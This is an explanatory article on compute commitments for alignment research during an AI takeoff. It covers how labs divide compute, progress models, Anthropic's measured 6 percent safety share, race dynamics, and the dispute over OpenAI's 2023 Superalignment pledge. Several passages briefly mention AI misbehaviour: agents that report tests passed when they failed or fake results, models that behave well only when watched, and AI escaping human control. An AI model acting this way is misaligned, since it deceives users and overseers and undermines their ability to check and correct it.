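# Compute commitments for alignment research during an AI takeoff

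## How an AI lab's compute becomes research, and what a compute commitment is

A compute commitment is a promise or rule that reserves a stated share of an AI developer's computing power for safety work. The safety work discussed here is mostly alignment research, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and detecting when they do not. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in 2023. New proposals followed in 2026, as evidence came out that AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors.

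Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips. It is usually measured in chip-hours, converted to one chip type because labs use a mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's H100 as the common type and compares chips by their rated 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, an Amazon Trainium2 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, and an Nvidia GB200 to about two and a half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

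### What a lab does with its chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into three uses: capabilities research, which makes models more able; safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm; and serving customers. The shares add up to one, so every point that safety gains comes out of one of the other two. Gan starts from 50 percent for capabilities, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. (These are assumptions for an economic model. Measured shares at real labs are a separate matter.)

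Actual accounts need more lines than three. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish a regular breakdown of their compute, and they give an invented example of what one might look like:

| Use | What runs there | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | Training runs for stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, and the agents that do this work | 64% |
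| Serving customers | Finished models answering customers' requests | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds training | Requests and answers that the lab later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including safety research of that kind | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime, new racks not yet in service | 7% |

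Research agents are AI systems that write code, launch experiments and read the results with little supervision. They run as internal inference, meaning that the lab runs its own models for its own purposes. Dean and Larsen count this compute under capabilities or safety, depending on the work it supports, rather than as a separate category. Someone who looked only at training runs and experiments would miss it.

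A lab can mostly move chips between these lines. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded the available capacity. But it also warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Cloud companies also run some of the customer traffic for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own services, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may not be able to switch those chips to research. That traffic took only roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Management decides most of the split, so a lab can make promises about it.

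### Why compute buys researchers during a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems do much of AI research and capabilities rise far faster than before. The AI systems doing the research produce better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics who think this loop won't get very far, because progress will be limited by the slow physical work of developing and making hardware.

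The early part of the loop is already running in at least one lab. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

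When AI agents do research, a compute commitment supplies researchers as well as experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into its codebase as of May 2026. Writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time there, but they still take compute. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share findings. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week or so. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, or a little over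 $22 an hour. This puts a compute price on agent labour, but it doesn't prove that agents can do alignment research in general, because the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Before agents, a safety team of thirty people with a small compute budget ran fewer experiments, but it still had thirty researchers. Once agents do most of the work, the compute budget also determines how many researchers the team has. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* includes a guess that, around the point of full automation, a lab could run the equivalent of 20,000 agents in parallel, each at 50 times human speed and roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI scientist. Together they would equal a million researchers working at human speed. On this guess, each percentage point of the compute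 that runs agents provides the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and a lab could reassign them from safety to capabilities in an afternoon.

The number of AI workers a lab can run also grows over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, while the compute needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow about 25 times a year, though a lab could use some of the gain for smarter models or longer thinking. A safety team with a fixed quantity of chips would get only the tenfold gain, while a team with a fixed share of the lab's growing compute would get the full 25-fold gain.

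### A simple model of research progress

People in this debate mostly reason about the value of extra compute with a formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, which multiplies two inputs together after raising each to a power. Here the inputs are research labour and the compute that runs experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the reason for multiplying them: an idea is of no use until someone has the chips to test it, and chips are of no use until someone has an idea worth testing. Ryan Greenblatt set out the version that Tadepalli uses in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model):

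$$\text{progress} \;\propto\; L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is labour, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. "Progress" means the rate of progress at a given moment, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose agents do essentially all the research, and their labour doubles while experiment compute stays the same. Progress speeds up by only 46 percent ($2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$), because twice the labour shares the same experiment compute. Doubling experiment compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent ($2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$). Doubling both doubles the rate of progress ($1.46 \times 1.37 \approx 2$), because the exponents add up to one.

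Nobody has measured those exponents with any confidence. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, which would put the gain from doubling labour between 1.23 and 1.62. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the two inputs as about equally important, which gives 1.41. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four labs between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute. Their baseline estimate made the two substitutes, but a second estimate, which accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art models, made them complements. Doubling labour gives a gain of more than 1.46 if they are substitutes and less if they are complements, because the scarcer input then holds back the other.

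Greenblatt's labour term $L$ measures speed. Doubling it is like having everyone at the company work and think twice as fast, which helps more than doubling the number of agents. Cotra likewise compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much better than giving each a team of ten. The formula describes research on algorithms, which Greenblatt takes to be about two-thirds of AI progress, with the rest coming from bigger training runs. It doesn't show whether alignment research responds to labour and compute in the same way, which remains an open question.

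Still, the formula is useful for a drafter, because in a takeoff both inputs come out of the same chips. Let a safety team have $S$ chip-hours, run agents on a fraction $a$ of them and run experiments on the rest. Assume, generously, that labour rises in proportion to the chips running agents. Then

$$\text{progress} \;\propto\; (aS)^{0.55}\,\big((1-a)S\big)^{0.45} \;=\; S \times a^{0.55}(1-a)^{0.45}$$

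The best split puts 55 percent into agents, but doubling $S$ doubles progress at any fixed split. However, if a commitment covers only the chips that run experiments, and the team's agents have to compete for compute from the lab's general pool, doubling the promised amount might multiply progress by only 1.37.

The same distinction affects how much capabilities research slows when its share of compute is cut. Gan assumes that halving the share slows the research to about 71 percent of its former pace. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same figure, 73 percent, if the lab halves experiment compute and labour stays fixed. If the agents lose half their compute too, the pace falls to 50 percent. Estimates of how much a given cut would slow a lab therefore depend heavily on how much of its labour agents already do.

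An increase in either input also tends to increase the other. Tadepalli argues that when a lab's researchers become faster, the lab has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to under half. If that's right, better agents increase demand for capabilities experiments, and some of those experiments will use compute that safety teams would otherwise use.

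### The parts of a compute commitment

A commitment that someone could keep or break has six parts:

- The base is the total to which the promised share applies, such as all compute, research compute only, or the compute a lab owned on one date.
- The share is the percentage of the base.
- A definition of what counts fixes which work may draw on the share.
- A start date or a trigger brings the commitment into force. A trigger is a capability level or an event.
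- The enforcer is whoever can make the lab pay a price for falling short.
- The checker is whoever looks at the records and confirms the figure.

The same allocation of compute can produce different safety percentages, depending on the base and on what counts as safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities R&D, treated as the safety research, is 4 percent of all compute and 6 percent of R&D compute. If the safeguard classifiers also count as safety, and the base excludes customer use and idle machines, the figure is 11 percent.

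If a commitment's base is the compute a lab holds on a single date, the commitment shrinks as a share of the lab's total compute as the lab grows. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the takeoff period, then 20 percent of what a lab holds on signing day is 10 percent of its compute half a year later, 5 percent after a year and about 1 percent after two. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had this kind of base, covering 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then.

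People can also disagree about whether a commitment's trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires, among other things, that capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, on reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. If a compute commitment had used this threshold as its trigger, it would have been in force by Cotra's reading but not yet by Anthropic's.

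The share can be a floor, meaning a minimum for safety research, or a cap, meaning a maximum for capabilities research. If a lab did only those two kinds of research, a 20 percent floor on safety and an 80 percent cap on capabilities would be the same rule. They differ because labs also use compute to serve customers. In the example allocation, a 20 percent floor on safety research would require 16 more points, and the lab could take all of them from the 19 that serve customers, leaving capabilities research at full speed. For a cap, Dean and Larsen show capabilities research falling from 66 percent (which includes the customer traffic that feeds training) to 20, with serving customers then taking 51 percent of the total. Most of the freed compute goes to selling access to existing models. The cap slows the arrival of stronger AI, which people in this debate call pacing, but it does not require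 the lab to use any more compute for safety.

A rule can combine the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research, which together cap the share for capabilities research. For example, if customers must get at least 50 percent and safety at least 20 percent, capabilities research can get no more than 30 percent.

Whoever drafts a commitment has to define safety compute first, because a percentage means little until the lab and the checker agree on which jobs it covers. The drafter then chooses between a floor, a cap and a trigger, sets the size of the share, and decides which other use gives up the compute and when. Finally, the drafter needs someone with the power to enforce the commitment and someone with enough access to tell whether the lab is keeping it.

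## What share safety gets when nothing is promised

A compute commitment changes something only if it promises more than safety work would have received anyway. A drafter therefore needs an estimate of the default share, which is the chip-hours that went to safety over some period divided by the lab's total chip-hours in that period. Anthropic appears to be the only large lab that has published enough to attempt the calculation.

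### One measured week at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. In a separate snapshot from August, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work. Claude leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research takes, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

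The three figures can't be added together, because the 26 percent is a share of work and the other two are shares of compute. The compute shares probably overlap, since an agent running a safety experiment would seem to count toward both.

A single week is also a weak basis for estimating the default share, because a lab's compute use changes as training runs start and end. If a safety team uses a steady 6 units of compute while the lab's total R&D use varies between 80 and 120 units, the safety share varies between 7.5 and 5 percent. Anthropic also chose the week and decided what counted as safety work. It plans to embed independent evaluators who will monitor metrics like these, but the July numbers are its own estimates.

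Converting 6 percent of R&D compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to R&D. Gan reports that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan doesn't name the lab there, but it is probably Anthropic, because the same paper quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing on how the company manages its chips. The 73 percent would include free users, safeguards and idle machines as well as research, and it measures dollars instead of chip-hours.

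| Assumed R&D share of all compute | Where the assumption comes from | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Gan's starting split, capabilities plus safety | 3.3% |
| 68% | Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure | 4.1% |
| 73% | The lab's accounts, if all spending outside paying customers were R&D | 4.4% |

A reasonable central guess is that safety gets about 4 percent of all compute. Its share can't exceed 6 percent on Anthropic's definition, even if the lab had no customers. A promise of "5 percent for safety" would therefore be a small cut if it meant 5 percent of R&D compute, and probably a modest increase if it meant 5 percent of all compute.

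OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable figure. Outside estimates of OpenAI's total compute and spending growth don't list safety separately. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023 concerned future use, so it can't be used as a measurement. Because Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-focused lab, the others may be below 6 percent, but this is only a guess. A lab that defines safety more broadly could easily report a higher share even if it did less safety work.

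### Rivalry between labs

Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on pacing. It doesn't say in which direction, but this suggests that the current split depends partly on what competitors are doing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the standard formal treatment, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

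Suppose everyone's capability is known and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader picks safety $s$, the second team can overtake only by going below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is then worth just under $s - \Delta$ to it, and staying behind is worth $(1 - e)s$. It stays behind if

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So the most safety the leader can choose is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, that limit is 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. With half enmity, the limit is 0.2. Adding teams lowers the limit because it shrinks the typical lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

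Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

In the model, the effect of a commitment depends on whom it binds. Suppose again that the lead is 0.1 and enmity is full. If every team must keep safety at 0.2 or above, the second team can't go below 0.2, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.3 and still win. If the rule binds only the leader, at 0.2, the second team wins by choosing just under 0.1, which leaves safety about the same as with no rule but changes the winner.

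All of this assumes that giving compute to safety slows capabilities research, and the Anthropic figure lets us estimate by how much. Doubling safety's share of R&D compute from 6 to 12 percent, with all of the increase taken from capabilities research, would cut the capabilities share from 94 to 88 percent. If research pace scales with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, capabilities research would slow by about 3 percent. If agents do all the research and their chips are cut in the same proportion as those for experiments, it would slow by about 6 percent. A year's worth of progress would therefore take 12 to 25 days longer.

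This delay would matter little to a lab with a comfortable lead. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is on course to have a lead of less than a month. If that's right, doubling the safety share once could use up much of that lead. The lab could avoid the delay by taking the chips from customers, though it would lose revenue.

The model crudely assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once. Real labs see each other's releases every few weeks and can respond. The model also leaves out customers who would refuse to buy an unsafe product, so safety brings a team no benefit during the race. The prediction that labs cut safety under competitive pressure is much more reliable than any particular number the model produces.

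### Benefits that go to others, and chips that can move

Even a lab without rivals would probably fund too little safety research, for the same reason that factories without pollution rules emit too much. If an AI system escapes human control, most of the harm falls on people who neither own the lab nor buy from it. A company can lose at most what it is worth, so harm beyond that amount doesn't add to its losses.

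If each doubling of safety compute removes the same amount of expected harm, the amount worth buying is proportional to the harm the buyer counts. A lab that counts one-tenth of the total harm then buys one-tenth as much safety compute as it would if it counted all the harm.

A reasonable objection is that the people who run AI labs don't base their decisions only on the company's accounts. They would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else, and many of them say they took the job because of this risk. The objection is weaker for research that mainly benefits other labs. If Anthropic spends a million chip-hours on a better way to detect deception and publishes it, competitors can learn the method by reading about it. A lab that cares whether its competitors' AI is safe (low enmity, in the race model) also benefits when they use the method, but it funds all of the research itself.

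Safety research can also lose compute in a busy allocation meeting where nobody has bad incentives. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and says that demand has exceeded supply, so every week somebody is short of chips. A stalled training run or a customer getting error messages has visible consequences and a date attached, while a safety experiment that slips by a month usually has neither.

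Safety's share is easy to cut because it is so small. Moving 3 of its 6 points to capabilities research gives capabilities only 3 percent more compute but halves what safety has. An executive who does this during a big training run might consider the change negligible. For the same reason, leaders who care about the safety budget can protect it, or give the chips back, with little loss to capabilities research. But they have to pay attention each time, because without a commitment, moving the chips breaks no rule.

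### Better agents make capabilities experiments more valuable

During a takeoff there is an additional pull on compute, and it gets stronger as AI agents get better at research. In Greenblatt's formula, $L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$, the gain from one more unit of experiment compute is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, each extra chip becomes $K^{0.55}$ times as valuable, because researchers who used to have one idea ready to test now have several that need chips.

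METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best evidence on how large $K$ has become. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evaluation. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

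The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

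*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to messier work. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations", so full publication might not have settled the matter.

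If capabilities progress doubles in speed, researchers' labour must have sped up by much more, because it is only one input. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much more. Bigger training runs contribute part of overall progress, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute didn't change, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, which brings the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Redwood Research earlier guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double the pace of overall progress.

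According to the formula, if experiment compute is held fixed, a fivefold speed-up makes an additional experiment chip 2.4 times as valuable to capabilities research, and a tenfold speed-up makes it 3.5 times as valuable. Unless a lab cared very little about progress, it would move more compute to capabilities experiments.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did not do this, because training compute and R&D compute are different, and ruling out the first leaves the second as a possible cause. If a lab can get chips at a constant price and AI makes its researchers $K$ times as productive, the formula implies that the lab should add experiment compute until that has also grown $K$ times. Progress then speeds up by $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$, with AI accounting for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent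 for the extra compute, and the remaining 20 percent has other causes. The argument also implies that researchers need only have become two or three times as fast to produce the algorithmic progress that Cotra describes.

Chips probably don't come at a constant price, because a lab that is short of compute has to take them from training runs or customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports Tadepalli's answer that AI gets back to 80 percent of the credit only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. The formula gives a similar figure, roughly 2.4 times. If the cost rose that fast, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment that constant prices would call for. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that must think about compute all the time. Some of the staff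 interviews support this doubt. One researcher told METR of now being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

Still, this is an inference from what a sensible lab would do. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how its R&D compute changed over the year. One could also read METR as crediting AI with the effects of the extra compute, since without AI there would have been fewer ideas to test with it. The two accounts would then differ mainly in whether they attribute those effects to AI or to compute.

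A more basic doubt is whether AI caused the acceleration at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. So each lab may have sped up once, at different times but for the same reason. This fits the public data quite well. METR allows for something like it in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of why the faster pace has lasted. Its reasons for thinking so are redacted.

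Safety's share of compute depends on whether agents raise the value of capabilities experiments more than that of safety experiments. By the same formula, agents that speed up safety researchers also make safety experiments more valuable, so the split would stay the same if agents helped both equally and the lab's priorities didn't change. There are two reasons to expect a shift toward capabilities. First, the measured speed-up is on well-specified tasks, which are more common in capabilities research, where a benchmark score can show whether an idea worked. Second, faster capabilities progress earns money and protects a lab's position, so the lab has a reason to fund it as soon as it becomes cheaper.

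### From 6 percent to 3 without a cut

Safety's share of compute can halve even if the safety team keeps every chip it has. Say a lab has 100 units of R&D compute, with 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities. As agents improve, researchers have more ideas than they can test, so the lab doubles its R&D compute to 200. The safety team didn't ask for more, or asked and was told to wait. It still has 6 units, which is now 3 percent of the total. Capabilities research has 194, a little over twice what it had.

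This could happen quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data note by Josh You, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Spending that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. If R&D compute grew at this rate and safety's chips stayed fixed, safety's share would fall from 6 percent to 3 percent after six months and 1.5 percent after a year. In the example, the safety team would need only 6 of the 100 new units to stay at 6 percent.

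Better models would help the safety team's agents too, so its output would also grow, but differences in chips would leave a gap between safety and capabilities research. Apart from the improvement both share, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of between 1.4 (if its pace scales with the square root of compute) and 2.1 (if it scales in proportion to compute). Each step in capabilities then gets between half and 70 percent as much safety research as the previous step.

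In ordinary times a lab could notice this shortfall and catch up over the following year. In a takeoff, the lab uses each generation of models to build, test and supervise the next. If it can't tell whether the current models do that work honestly, it may pass on flaws to their successors, and it has less reason to trust the safety research they produce. By the time the shortfall is obvious, the models may be several steps ahead of the methods for checking them.

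That argument assumes that more compute would have produced useful alignment research, which is far from settled. It also assumes that the research has to happen while capabilities are advancing, but a lab might reasonably keep safety's share low now and raise it sharply later, when its agents are better and it has more chips. CA23 interprets Anthropic's actions as this kind of plan, in which the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead to do alignment research.

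A month-long pause with all R&D compute on safety uses as much compute as almost 17 months at 6 percent. If safety research also scales with the square root of compute, that month yields about as much as four months of research at the old rate. By the same rule, doubling safety's share to 12 percent for the year beforehand adds about five months of research and shortens the lead by about 12 days. During the pause, the lab would have better agents and more chips than in the year before, which could easily make the pause the better option. But it can happen only if the lab still has a month of lead by then and its leaders are willing to stop, and by CA23's estimate a month of lead is already doubtful.

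### Why the default might be adequate

The best reason to expect labs to fund alignment without any promise is that they need models that do what users want in order to sell them. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files, or reports that tests passed when they failed, loses customers. Labs have the same interest in their own research agents, since an agent that fakes results wastes chips and time. Much of this work may never appear in a safety budget. Dean and Larsen, for example, would classify work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The 6 percent could therefore understate what Anthropic spends on getting its models to behave, depending on where the line between safety and capabilities was drawn.

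Companies have a strong commercial incentive to fix failures that customers notice. The incentive is weak for a model that behaves well when watched but would act differently given the chance, because such a model sells well until then. It is also weak for research on systems that don't exist yet. The market probably funds a lot of alignment research, but too little of the kind that matters most in a takeoff.

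Incidents may partly make up for the lack of a commitment. After a public failure, customers, regulators and staff all press for more safety work, and a lab can move chips to it within days. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a lab's compute shares before and after an incident. The money that follows an incident also goes towards preventing a repeat of it. An incident helps only if it does limited damage and comes early enough to leave time to act on it, and a takeoff shortens that time.

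Total compute spending is also growing fourfold a year, so safety's budget would double every year even if its share halved each time. If safety kept its July share of 4 percent of Anthropic's compute for the whole third quarter, and spending follows chip-hours, safety compute cost about $400 million in those three months. That is nearly as much as the company spent on all its compute in 2023, and enough to repeat its $18,000 experiment with Claude agents some 22,000 times.

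Whether this is reassuring depends on whether alignment can be solved once and for all. If a fixed amount of research would solve it, the absolute quantity matters, and a shrinking share of a fast-growing total may be fine. If each more capable generation of models brings new problems, the amount of safety research per step of capability matters, and a falling share is a bad sign however large the budget. People who want compute commitments mostly hold the second view. The experiment with Claude agents gives them some support, since the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

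## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023 and the dispute over whether it was kept

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to put 20 percent of its compute into a single safety problem, a very large commitment if 4 percent of compute is anything like a normal share for safety. Ten months later it dissolved the team that led the work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise. Both accounts could be accurate, because the promise can be read as committing amounts of compute that differ by a factor of at least fifteen.

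### The promise

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post about controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Developers align current models partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, test whether that system was itself aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to align its successors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

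The pledge was already designed for a time when AI would do the research. The plan also implies that the team would need most of its compute late, after it had an automated researcher to run.

The post states the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI pledges 20 percent of the compute "secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, and says the team is its main research bet but many other teams will contribute. OpenAI added that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT.

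Within weeks people were describing the pledge differently. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike stuck to 20 percent of the compute "secured so far". When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Leike, the host's introduction described the pledge as more than 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. The South China Morning Post reported it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had yet to buy.

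### What the team received

The main account of what happened next is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, a Fortune article based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

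According to one source, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If that's right, OpenAI never built the pledge into its budget. If the other five are right, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing in the company.

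Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. In public posts, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. It said their work would continue across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI were left.

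In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic later gave to its Claude agents. But one of Kahn's sources said that lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The summary doesn't specify whether this is a share of chips or of computing capacity, or over what period. A team with 2 percent of the chips could have well under 2 percent of the compute if its chips were older. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as its successor, the H100.

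Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost its budget may not be neutral. But they had a reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms. The refusals don't prove that OpenAI treated safety worse than other work, because nobody has reported how often it refused other teams. But the shortfall is well supported. Six sources agreed on it, Leike complained of it under his own name, and when OpenAI did respond, it disputed what it had promised but did not dispute the share of compute the team received.

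### OpenAI's reply

In a July 2024 letter to Altman, five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. He gave no percentage and listed no steps for this commitment. The next day, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across ...".

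| Statement | 20 percent of what | Over what period | For what work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening paragraph, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Not stated for the compute | The new team's effort |
| Announcement, later paragraph, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
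| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team less than the full 20 percent without breaking its word, because the later paragraph of the announcement says that many teams would contribute. Broadening the pledge from superintelligence alignment to "safety efforts" is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI had described its work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias as separate from the new effort, but a year later that work could count towards the 20 percent.

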